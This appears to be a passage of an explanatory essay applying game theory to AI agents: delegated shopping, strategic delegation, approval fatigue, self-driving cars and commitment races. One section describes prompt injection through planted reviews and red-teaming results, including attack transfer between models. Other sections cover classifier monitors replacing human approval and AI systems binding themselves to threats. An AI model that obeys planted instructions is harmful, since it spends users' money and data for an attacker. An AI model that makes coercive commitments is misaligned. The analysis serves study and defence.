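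Putting off an irreversible step has value even if nobody answers, because the agent may know more later and can still choose whether to take the step. Economists call this option value. An agent can often get some of it with little effort, for instance by running a script on a copy of the data before running it on the original.

### Approval by habit

A person's approval is a useful check only if that person might have refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself show that users would approve anything, because most commands are harmless.

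Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative, but the decline within sessions is harder to attribute to either factor.

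In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose the human approves every good action and catches a share k of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 4k more than acting at once. This gain is 4 with a faultless human, 0.54 with the average tester, and 0.2 with a tester who has already clicked through 50 prompts. Approval is also weaker evidence when the human misses bad actions. A faultless human's approval raises the probability that the action is good from 60% to 100%, while the average tester's raises it only to 63%.

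People catch many more threats when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which about a third of the commands were threats. Players caught about two thirds of the threats under time pressure. However, they knew to look for threats, and real threats are far rarer.

Close attention doesn't guarantee an independent decision either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 analysts work through a policy question with an AI agent. At four points there were two defensible options, and the agent favoured one chosen by coin flip. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so agreeing was not a mistake, and experts might not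 accept a bad argument as readily. But the result shows that a person can keep the right to decide while the agent settles most of the decisions, which makes advice much closer to delegation than it is in Dessein's model.

### How much autonomy users grant

By the middle of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Outside coding, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action.

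The length of unsupervised work has grown more unevenly. In its February study, Anthropic found that the median stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within about three months. The agent also limited itself to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

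One reason to let an AI act is that asking a person first takes up their time, which the off-switch game ignores. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But people who read less may miss errors. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals do the same data-science assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of it but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to finish less of the assessment so they could check the agent's work.

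Since August 2026, Anthropic has been moving the approval of individual actions from users to a classifier, a program that blocks commands it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

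The classifier is a poor substitute for the human in the off-switch game, though, because the human is useful to ask for knowing what they want. A classifier can detect a command that deletes a database, but perhaps only the user can say whether anyone still needs the database. Users seem to supply that knowledge when the question is large enough to interest them. They refuse 3% of individual commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work.

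## Who are the players when an agent acts for someone?

Even a small purchase involves more parties than a person and the AI system acting for them. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy wireless headphones for under $150. The agent searches an online marketplace, reads listings and reviews, gets a price from a program that acts for the seller, and pays with the user's card. At least six parties besides the shopping agent have a stake in the result or can affect it.

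| Party | Stake | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| User | Good headphones at a low price | Writes the instructions, sets a spending limit, returns the goods |
| Developer | Fees and reputation | Trains the model, adds hidden instructions, decides when the agent must ask |
| Platform | Commission and advertising income | Ranks the listings, admits or blocks agents |
| Seller | Profit on the sale | Writes the listing, instructs its own agent |
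| Seller's agent | Whatever its instructions and training reward | Quotes a price, offers a discount |
| Outside attacker | Money or data | Plants instructions in a review |

These moves happen at very different times. The developer may have trained the model a year before the user wanted headphones, and the platform set its rules without knowing about this user. An analyst can leave some parties out, depending on the question. For instance, an analyst working out what discount the seller's agent should offer can usually treat the platform's rules as fixed.

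The developer is harder to leave out, because its choices affect many purchases at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* expects shopping agents to make it much easier to search and compare prices, but points out that nobody can specify a user's preferences completely, so an agent's choices will differ somewhat from the user's own. The user may then get the wrong headphones. If many agents err in the same direction, prices will also stop reflecting what people want. This second problem disappears if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Mistakes by copies of one model are unlikely to cancel out this way. If the copies all slightly favour the same marketplace, sellers elsewhere will lose a noticeable number of sales, even though individual users will notice little difference.

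Such errors don't always hurt buyers. An agent that refuses to pay $150 when its user would have may sometimes miss a purchase. But if enough agents refuse, the seller has a reason to charge less. The paper reviews theoretical work in which lower prices more than make up for the agents' mistakes.

### Player or instrument?

The shopping agent is missing from the table. One reason to leave it out is that it has no stake in the headphones. If it overpays, the user loses the money. On this view, the agent is an instrument, and its behaviour is the strategy the user has chosen, like an investor's standing order to a broker to sell at a certain price.

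In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) analyse programs that play games against each other by treating the people who submit the programs as the players, which lets them apply ordinary Nash equilibrium. They admit that this sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should reason. It may still be the right perspective for designers, who have to decide what program to submit.

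On the opposing view, the user wrote only a sentence, and the developer's training supplied the rest of the strategy. If payoffs other than the user's predict the agent's choices better, the analyst should list the agent as a player with those payoffs.

A player in the usual sense needs reasonably stable payoffs, and the evidence that language models have them is mixed. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites one group of experiments in which models behaved as if they were maximising expected utility, and later work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. An agent whose choices vary with the wording of a request does not fit that definition well, and it may be better to model part of its behaviour as chance.

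In the example of delegated spending, where the agent always spent b too much, b offers a practical test of whether to count the agent as a player. If b is zero, the agent does what the person would have done with the same information, and an analyst can leave it off the list of players. If b is not zero, somebody else's payoffs are affecting the choice, and the analyst has to find out whose. If the bias comes from the developer's commission, the agent is acting partly for the developer. The case for counting the agent as a player is clearest when nobody intended the bias, such as when it is an accident of training.

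Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide who should pay if an agent breaks a contract. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes two options, the first of which treats the agent as an instrument. Every agent that makes contracts must have a registered person or company behind it that is responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and it usually limits a principal's liability to what the agent had real or apparent authority to do. The scope of that authority is hard to determine if the instruction was "make $1 million".

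The second option is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation. It could then sue and be sued, but suing it would achieve little unless it had assets that a court could seize. An agent without such assets could break a contract without penalty, and a seller who knows this has less reason to deal with it.

### Choosing an agent to influence a rival's

A principal may prefer an agent that doesn't share its aims, because of how other players will respond to that agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* traces this idea to Thomas Schelling in 1960. John Vickers applied it to competing firms in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd worked out what incentives the owners of such firms would give their managers.

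Suppose two firms make the same product, and the margin on each unit (its price minus its cost) is 30 minus the firms' total output. If the first firm makes q₁ units and the second makes q₂, the first firm's profit is

q₁ × (30 − q₁ − q₂).

The first firm's best output is 15 − q₂/2, so it should make half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from its rival. The same is true of the second firm. Their outputs are best replies to each other only when both firms make 10 units. The margin is then also 10, so each firm earns 100.

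Now suppose each owner delegates the decision to an agent. The second owner's agent maximises profit, but the first owner tells its agent to act as though every unit earned 7.5 more than it does. Fershtman and Judd get the same effect by rewarding a manager partly for sales rather than profit, which makes the manager give less weight to costs. The first agent's best reply becomes 18.75 − q₂/2. The second agent knows this, so it expects more output from the first and cuts its own. In equilibrium, the first firm produces 15 units and the second produces 7.5. The margin falls to 7.5, and the first firm earns 112.5 while its rival earns 56.25.

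The first firm gains from its extra output only because the rival makes less. If the rival still made 10 units, the first firm would lose money on that extra output.

The second owner can do the same. Against this aggressive agent, the right instruction raises the second firm's profit from 56.25 to about 63 and cuts the first firm's to about 74. The first owner would then want to adjust its own instruction, and so on. The instructions are best replies to each other when both owners tell their agents to add 6 to the margin.

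| Instructions | Outputs | Margin | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents maximise profit | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| Only the first agent is aggressive | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both agents are aggressive | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

The owners are in much the same position as the traders in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has a reason to make its agent aggressive, and both end up poorer as a result. Their customers benefit because they get 24 units instead of 20 and pay less for each.

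All this depends on the rival's agent observing the instruction. Suppose the first owner secretly instructs its agent to be aggressive, and the second agent expects an ordinary competitor and makes 10 units. The first agent then makes 13.75, the margin drops to 6.25, and the first firm earns about 86, less than the 100 it would have earned without the instruction.

Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives. They argue that owners seldom change managers' contracts, so rivals would learn the terms over time. The assumption is less plausible for AI agents, whose instructions are usually hidden and can be rewritten in seconds. Even if an owner publishes its agent's instructions, a rival has little reason to rely on them unless the owner can bind itself not to change them.

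Aggression also works only against an agent that responds to it. If the second owner orders its agent to make exactly 10 units whatever happens, the first owner's best choice is also 10, and both earn 100. But an agent with a fixed order can't adjust when demand changes, and that ability is a large part of the reason for having an agent. Fershtman and Judd therefore build uncertainty about the market into their model, which gives owners a reason to leave the decision to someone better informed.

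The results reverse if firms compete by setting prices for slightly different products, as most online shops do. When one firm raises its price, its rival can profitably charge more too, so each owner wants a less aggressive agent. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both maximise profit directly, each charges 4 and earns 32. If each owner can make its agent act as though the firm had a cost per unit, and the other agent can see this, each firm ends up charging about 4.36 and earning about 33.3. The owners gain and the customers lose, but a regulator looking for collusion would find no agreement between the firms, because each owner instructed its agent independently.

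Fershtman and Judd also show that, for firms that compete on quantity, the incentive to distort an agent's aims shrinks as the number of firms grows. Strategic delegation is therefore mainly a concern where a few large firms compete. AI could make it more common there, because an owner can in theory give an AI agent whatever preferences it likes, which it can't do with a human manager. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests studying strategic delegation as a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. It warns of a race to the bottom, in which principals keep choosing tougher agents and destroy some of the value they are trying to divide.

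### Well-aligned agents and a bad result

In those examples, the owners distort their agents' aims on purpose. Conitzer and Oesterheld show that things can go badly wrong even if nobody does this and every agent has almost exactly the right aims. They use the Traveler's Dilemma, a game Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994.

Two agents provide a service together, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. In the headphone purchase, one agent might check that the product suits the user while the other checks that the seller is honest. Each chooses a level of quality from 0 to 7, and the joint quality q is the lower of the two. The user cares only about q. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is lower than the other's, 2 if the levels are equal, and 0 if its own is higher. The bonus might come from training that slightly rewarded an agent for using less computing time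 than its partner.

If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But if the first agent drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the second agent's payoff falls to 6. The second agent could match the first at 6 and get 8, but it does better by choosing 5, which gives it 5 + 4 = 9. Now the first agent has the higher level and gets only 5, so it goes down to 4. The same thing happens at every level.

| Other agent's level | Payoff from matching it | Payoff from going one lower |
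|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | not possible |

The undercutting stops only when both agents have reached 0 and get 2 each. Neither can do better by changing only its own level. If one agent raises its level, the joint quality stays at 0, because the other part of the service is still worthless, and that agent loses its share of the bonus. Both agents choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

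An agent that thinks ahead can get to 0 without going through these steps one at a time. It can rule out 7, because 7 is never the best reply to anything the other agent might do. Once both have ruled out 7, the same argument rules out 6, and so on down to 0. The agents don't need to be good at reasoning to get there. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff to end up at 0 too.

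Whether the agents undercut each other depends on how the bonus compares with a single step in quality, not with the whole range. If quality ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of stopping at 7, a bonus of 4 would be negligible next to the value of good service, but the agents would still undercut each other down to the lowest level. Going one level lower reduces quality by 1 and raises an agent's bonus by 2. If the full bonus were 1 instead of 4, undercutting would still reduce quality by 1 but raise the bonus by only 0.5, and both agents choosing 7 would be an equilibrium, though not the only one. A developer who measures how closely an agent's aims match the user's overall could easily miss the problem, because it comes from a small conflict over each step.

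The same numbers can also describe a case that Conitzer and Oesterheld raise, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the two groups' aims conflict slightly. Aligning each agent better with its own principal would then make no difference. The principals would have to change the game, for instance by letting a mediator, a trusted program with published rules, choose for both sides.

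### When an outsider takes over the agent

The attacker in the headphone purchase has no contract with anyone and never speaks to the user. It enters the game by writing something the agent will read. A fake review that praises bad headphones may mislead the agent, but the agent is still trying to buy good ones for the user. After a successful prompt injection, the agent still has the user's card, address and permissions, but it chooses as if the attacker's payoffs were its own. In the triple (N, S, u), the agent's moves in S stay the same, but the attacker's payoffs in u now explain its choices.

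Game theory has a standard way to model a player whose payoffs the others don't know. The analyst assumes that the agent is hijacked with probability p and faithful with probability 1 − p. The other players know p but not which kind of agent they are facing. A seller who receives an order for ten pairs of headphones must then judge how likely it is that the user really wanted them. The user may not know whether the agent has been hijacked either. The hard part is finding a realistic value for p.

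Large public tests give some idea of how often attacks work. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition that focused on prompt injection. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

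Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the participants, unlike most real attackers, could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly what action they were trying to cause. More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's AI standards centre, suggests using such comparisons between models to decide which one to adopt.

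In another respect, a low success rate understates the danger, because an attacker can fail hundreds of times in private and then use the one attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had fooled, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. So the rate per attempt mostly measures how long it takes to find a working attack. Once an attacker has one, every user whose agent runs on the same model is exposed to it, and so are many users of other models.

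Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July results for attackers allowed up to 15 attempts. They succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded in about 38% of cases, rather than 20.0%. Persistence therefore helps less than one might expect, and some situations seem to be much easier to attack than others.

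In September, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that attacks through a web browser succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1, and never when Anthropic's automatic check on the agent's actions was also on. He concluded that defence was beating offence, at least for now. He also found that 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks had succeeded against an older model rather than Fable 5.1. Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. A user who chose an agent for its resistance to attack may therefore be using a different one partway through the task, with a different value of p.

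A user deciding whether to delegate needs to know how likely a purchase is to go wrong. If the agent saves $2 worth of time and a hijacking costs $500, delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of a hijacking is below about 0.4%. The test results don't give this probability, because they measure how often attacks succeed, and most product reviews contain no attack. How many do will depend partly on how many people let the same model do their shopping. With more users, an attacker can earn more from one attack that works on the model, and so has reason to put more effort into finding one.

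## How can an agent bind itself, and what happens when several try?

An owner who gives an agent aggressive instructions gains only if rivals believe the instructions will stay in force. To persuade them, the owner needs a *commitment*, which binds a player to a course of action by ensuring that the player either can't back out or loses something by doing so. A commitment is *credible* if others believe the player will carry it out.

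Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up options. Removing an option, unlike simply ignoring it, may change how other players respond. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This fails if the other driver doesn't see it happen, and if both drivers do it at once, neither can avoid a fatal crash.

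### A car and a pedestrian

A self-driving car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. In each cell, the first number is the car's payoff, which represents its passengers' interests, and the second is the pedestrian's.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 | 10, 0 |
| **Car yields** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one side goes and the other yields. In the third, both choose at random. If the car goes with probability p, the pedestrian gets 10 − 110p on average by going and 5 − 5p by yielding. These are equal when p is 1/21, and because the game is symmetrical, the pedestrian must also go with probability 1/21. Each side then gets about 4.76 on average, and they collide in one encounter out of 441 on average.

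Now suppose everyone knows that the car always yields. The pedestrian goes every time and gets 10, while the car gets 0. There are no collisions, and the combined payoff is slightly higher than when both sides randomise (10 against 9.52). But all the delay falls on the passengers, who may hardly move on a street with a steady flow of pedestrians.

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, predicted this for dense cities. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even where they have priority, partly because a few drivers are drunk or distracted. In the crossing game, a pedestrian should wait if the chance that the car won't stop is above 1/21. If a collision's payoff to each side were −10,000 instead of −100, that threshold would fall to 1/2,001. The unreliability of human drivers therefore works as a threat, although nobody chose to make it. A car that is sure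 to stop makes no such threat. Millard-Ball said in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* that its passengers would feel as if they were "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He thought that people might walk and cycle more in city centres as a result, unless planners fenced off the pavements.

It isn't clear that pedestrians take advantage of automated cars in this way. An Australian survey of 493 people, reviewed in *Wait or cross?* (2026), found them more willing to cross in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one. But *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found pedestrians more cautious around automated vehicles, perhaps because they didn't know how the vehicles would react.

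*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the theory on a real vehicle. Every half second, the controller checked whether the vehicle was on course to meet a pedestrian. If so, it chose between full and half speed at random, using the equilibrium probabilities of a step-by-step version of Chicken. In this version, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will. Each of 27 pedestrians made 20 crossings, and they yielded more often as they got closer to the vehicle, much as the model predicts. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts.

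For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and the pedestrians had to take small steps. Their behaviour fitted best if they considered a clash as bad as a three-second delay, though a real collision would be far worse. Soni and Fox suggest people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, and may also have trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle. Three people forced an emergency stop, and all three said they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The operator's presence made the vehicle safer, but it also weakened its threat to pedestrians who didn't yield.

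Engineers have built similar reasoning into driving software. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a leader-follower controller computes the other vehicle's best response to each move its own car could make, then picks the move with the best outcome for its own car, given that response. A setting chosen in advance determines which vehicle leads. If two manufacturers each set their cars to lead, each controller would choose its move as if the other car would give way.

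A leading car can also edge forward to claim the right of way, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes as using its commitment power. Predicting the follower, including their reaction time, is the hard part, according to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026). In *Driving is a Game* (2025), Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues have the car check whether other drivers respond as the game-theoretic forecast predicts, and drive more cautiously if they don't. Their planner did 11% better than earlier ones on simulated lane changes that require interaction. However, a driver who knows that the car will back down can ignore it when it edges forward.

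On real streets, Waymo's robotaxis may never have yielded as reliably as the theory assumes. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen of them driving past as he tried to cross a street in San Francisco. By June 2025, the cars had also begun to roll forward before a pedestrian had cleared the crosswalk, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). That December, a Waymo product director told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand in a busy city, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He didn't mention pedestrians exploiting the cars, so his account supports only part of Millard-Ball's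 argument.

Assertive driving doesn't have to cause many crashes. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, although that figure includes years when they drove less assertively. In the crossing game, a small doubt about whether the car will stop is enough to make a pedestrian wait, which avoids a collision.

A fleet can create that doubt more easily than a single driver can. Thousands of cars run the same software, so people who often meet them can learn roughly how likely the cars are to go. But an update can change the whole fleet's behaviour overnight, making past encounters a poor guide.

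### When moving first helps

Binding oneself first wins at Chicken, but not in every game. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) worked out what a player can gain by committing first. The leader commits to a strategy, which may be a random choice with fixed probabilities, and the follower sees this strategy and chooses a best reply. Unless the game has exact ties between payoffs, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously, or in any equilibrium where the players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light.

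The leader must be free to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to show rock first will lose to paper, but one who commits to picking each option a third of the time breaks even on average, because knowing those probabilities doesn't help the opponent.

The theorem also compares leading only with moving at the same time, not with following, which may be better still. In the earlier example of firms that set prices, each earned 32 when they chose simultaneously. If one firm sets its price first, it charges about 4.29 and earns 32.1, while the other charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. Both firms would therefore prefer to go second. In a talk, von Stengel suggested that players will struggle to agree on the order themselves, because they may both want to lead or both want to follow.

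Everything so far assumes that the follower sees the commitment clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage. In the example of firms choosing quantities, a firm that visibly commits to 15 units makes its rival cut back to 7.5. Suppose the rival's reading contains a small random error, so that any reading is possible whatever the first firm does. If the rival is certain that the first firm will make 15, it will treat any other reading as an error and make 7.5 whatever it reads. But then the first firm would earn more by making 11.25, and the rival should have expected that. The only quantities that neither firm wants to change are 10 each, the same as if neither had moved first.

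Noise has a different effect in the crossing game. The outcome in which the car goes and the pedestrian yields is a Nash equilibrium even without commitment, so it remains possible. But the outcome in which the car yields and the pedestrian goes becomes possible again, because a pedestrian who is certain that the car will yield can dismiss any sign that it won't as an error.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring random strategies. When these are allowed, his game always has an equilibrium that preserves nearly all of the advantage, as long as the noise is small. Which equilibrium will players reach? Schlag (2001) examined many ways in which players might learn, and found that almost all of them can lead to the outcome with no advantage. On the other hand, an experiment called *Perfect versus imperfect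 observability* tried four levels of signal quality and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A little noise therefore seems unlikely to destroy a commitment between people. Nobody should assume the same of software that is certain of its own forecast.

### Devices for binding an agent

Everyone at the crossing can see how a car moves. An agent that negotiates contracts online has to show its commitment in some other way, and what it can prove depends heavily on the method it uses.

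| Device | What it proves | To whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | What a program would do | Anyone who can understand it | Whether this is the program that will run |
| Attested hardware | Which program a chip has loaded | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker | What the program will do, and what the owner's other machines are running |
| Escrow or smart contract | That breaking a promise will cost the deposit | Anyone who trusts the escrow service or can inspect the contract | Whether a breach is worth more than the deposit |
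| Reputation | How an agent has behaved | Those who have dealt with it or heard about it | Whether it will behave the same way when more is at stake |

Published code and attested hardware work best together. An attested chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key the chip's maker built in. If an outsider finds that it matches the fingerprint of the published code, they know which program is running, at least until the owner restarts the machine with a different one.

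Reading the code doesn't help much if the program is a large neural network. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Researchers know how these are connected, but after years of work they still can't explain most of what the network does. It may be easier to put the commitment in a simple program around the network. If the payment software rejects every transfer over $100, the agent can't spend more than that in one transfer through that account, whatever goes on inside the model.

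A system with much more computing power could instead inspect agents and vouch for them. Agents might also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, then A and C can communicate through B. But agents would have to pay for the inspector, and a chain depends on the honesty of every agent in it.

Escrow works without anyone having to understand the agent. Suppose each trader in the Prisoner's Dilemma deposits 1.5 with a service that keeps the deposit of anyone who sends an empty box. A trader with an honest partner then gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. A trader with a dishonest partner gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Both traders should therefore cooperate, even if they will never meet again.

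A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold the deposits and pay them out by fixed rules, so the traders needn't trust a company to do this. But the contract can't open the parcels, so somebody has to report what was in them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a general problem. A commitment may execute perfectly and still produce the wrong result because someone misreported the facts.

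Sun and colleagues compare two ways to ensure that a program has done what it promised. One is cryptographic proof, which anyone can check without rerunning the program. In 2023 this made a model the size of GPT-2, tiny by today's standards, 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to monitor the program and penalise breaches. This needs less computation, and most systems in use relied on it, but it fails if one breach can earn more than the penalty. They cite incidents in which this led to losses of $20 million.

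Committing in public also exposes an agent's plans. On many blockchains, whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can see other people's orders, simulate the results, and insert their own purchase just ahead of a large one, so that the large buyer pays more. The party that is supposed to make everyone's commitments binding can therefore profit from them.

Reputation needs no special technology, but it depends on a stable identity. An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name, and Sun and colleagues consider bots more likely than people to fake identities. Even a genuine record may be out of date if the developer has replaced the underlying model.

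### Extortion, rigidity and the Dead Hand

The same devices can make threats credible. Suppose an agent has stolen a company's customer records and demands 50 to keep them private. Publishing them would cost the company 100. It would also cost the thief 1, because of the risk of getting caught. The company can refuse, since the thief would only lose by carrying out the threat. But suppose the thief first puts the records in a program that will publish them at midnight unless the company pays, and that the thief can't stop. Then the company does better to pay, losing 50 instead of 100.

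The company can defend itself the same way, by visibly removing its own ability to pay ransoms. It has to do this before the thief sets up the program, so that the thief has no reason to set it up. Otherwise, the program publishes the records anyway.

Commitments are also rigid, because a rule that nobody can override still applies in cases its designers didn't foresee. Self-driving cars have had a mild version of this problem, since traffic rules have exceptions. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Earlier that month, California had banned them from its freeways after several incidents, including one where a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo could correct its software, but if an agent has made its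 rules irrevocable, even its owner can't change them.

The most extreme example is automatic nuclear retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure that it could strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* refers to Soviet controls that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger, but other accounts describe a small crew in a bunker who would have made the final decision. Such a system can deter an attacker who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it, but only if the attacker knows the system exists, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

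False alarms are the other danger. If a fully automatic system had a 1% chance each year of launching on a false alarm, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years would be about 39%. In 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Such a judgement could not prevent a launch by a system designed so that no one can stop it from retaliating.

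### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, every player has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore shape the behaviour of those who commit later.

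"First" here depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. A commitment can influence only those who learn of it before making their own, so an agent that stays ignorant of it can't be coerced. Studying an opponent before deciding what to do usually helps, but in a commitment race it may reveal a commitment that leaves no better option than to submit. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it knows much, even though all of them would be better off if they took time to think first.

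The crossing game shows how being able to commit can hurt everyone when both sides can do it. Suppose each side can either bind itself to go before it reaches the crossing, or wait. If only one binds itself, the other sees this and yields, so the first gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both bind themselves at the same moment, they collide. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, which is worth about 4.76 to each. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself with a probability of about 5%. The average payoff falls from 4.76 to 4.52, and the chance of a collision roughly doubles, from 0.23% to 0.45%. In von Stengel and Zamir's game, where only one player can commit, the leader never loses from being able to do so.

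Commitments can conflict even when no player is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they have to divide 100 hours on a shared computer. The first system could use all 100 but the second could use only 50, and both get nothing if they disagree. One well-known standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 hours each. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is 66.7 hours for the first and 33.3 for the second. If the first system has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they will demand 116.7 hours between them, and each will regard the other as a bully.

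Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have worked out which commitments are sensible. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but that may not hold for AI systems. People find it hard to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, whereas an AI system might do it by changing its code. Its threats may also be large enough to outweigh any damage to its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and nobody has observed a race of this kind between AI systems.

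*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that an agent could remove the problem by refusing to look at the other side's plans until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the proposal could keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

### Commitments with conditions

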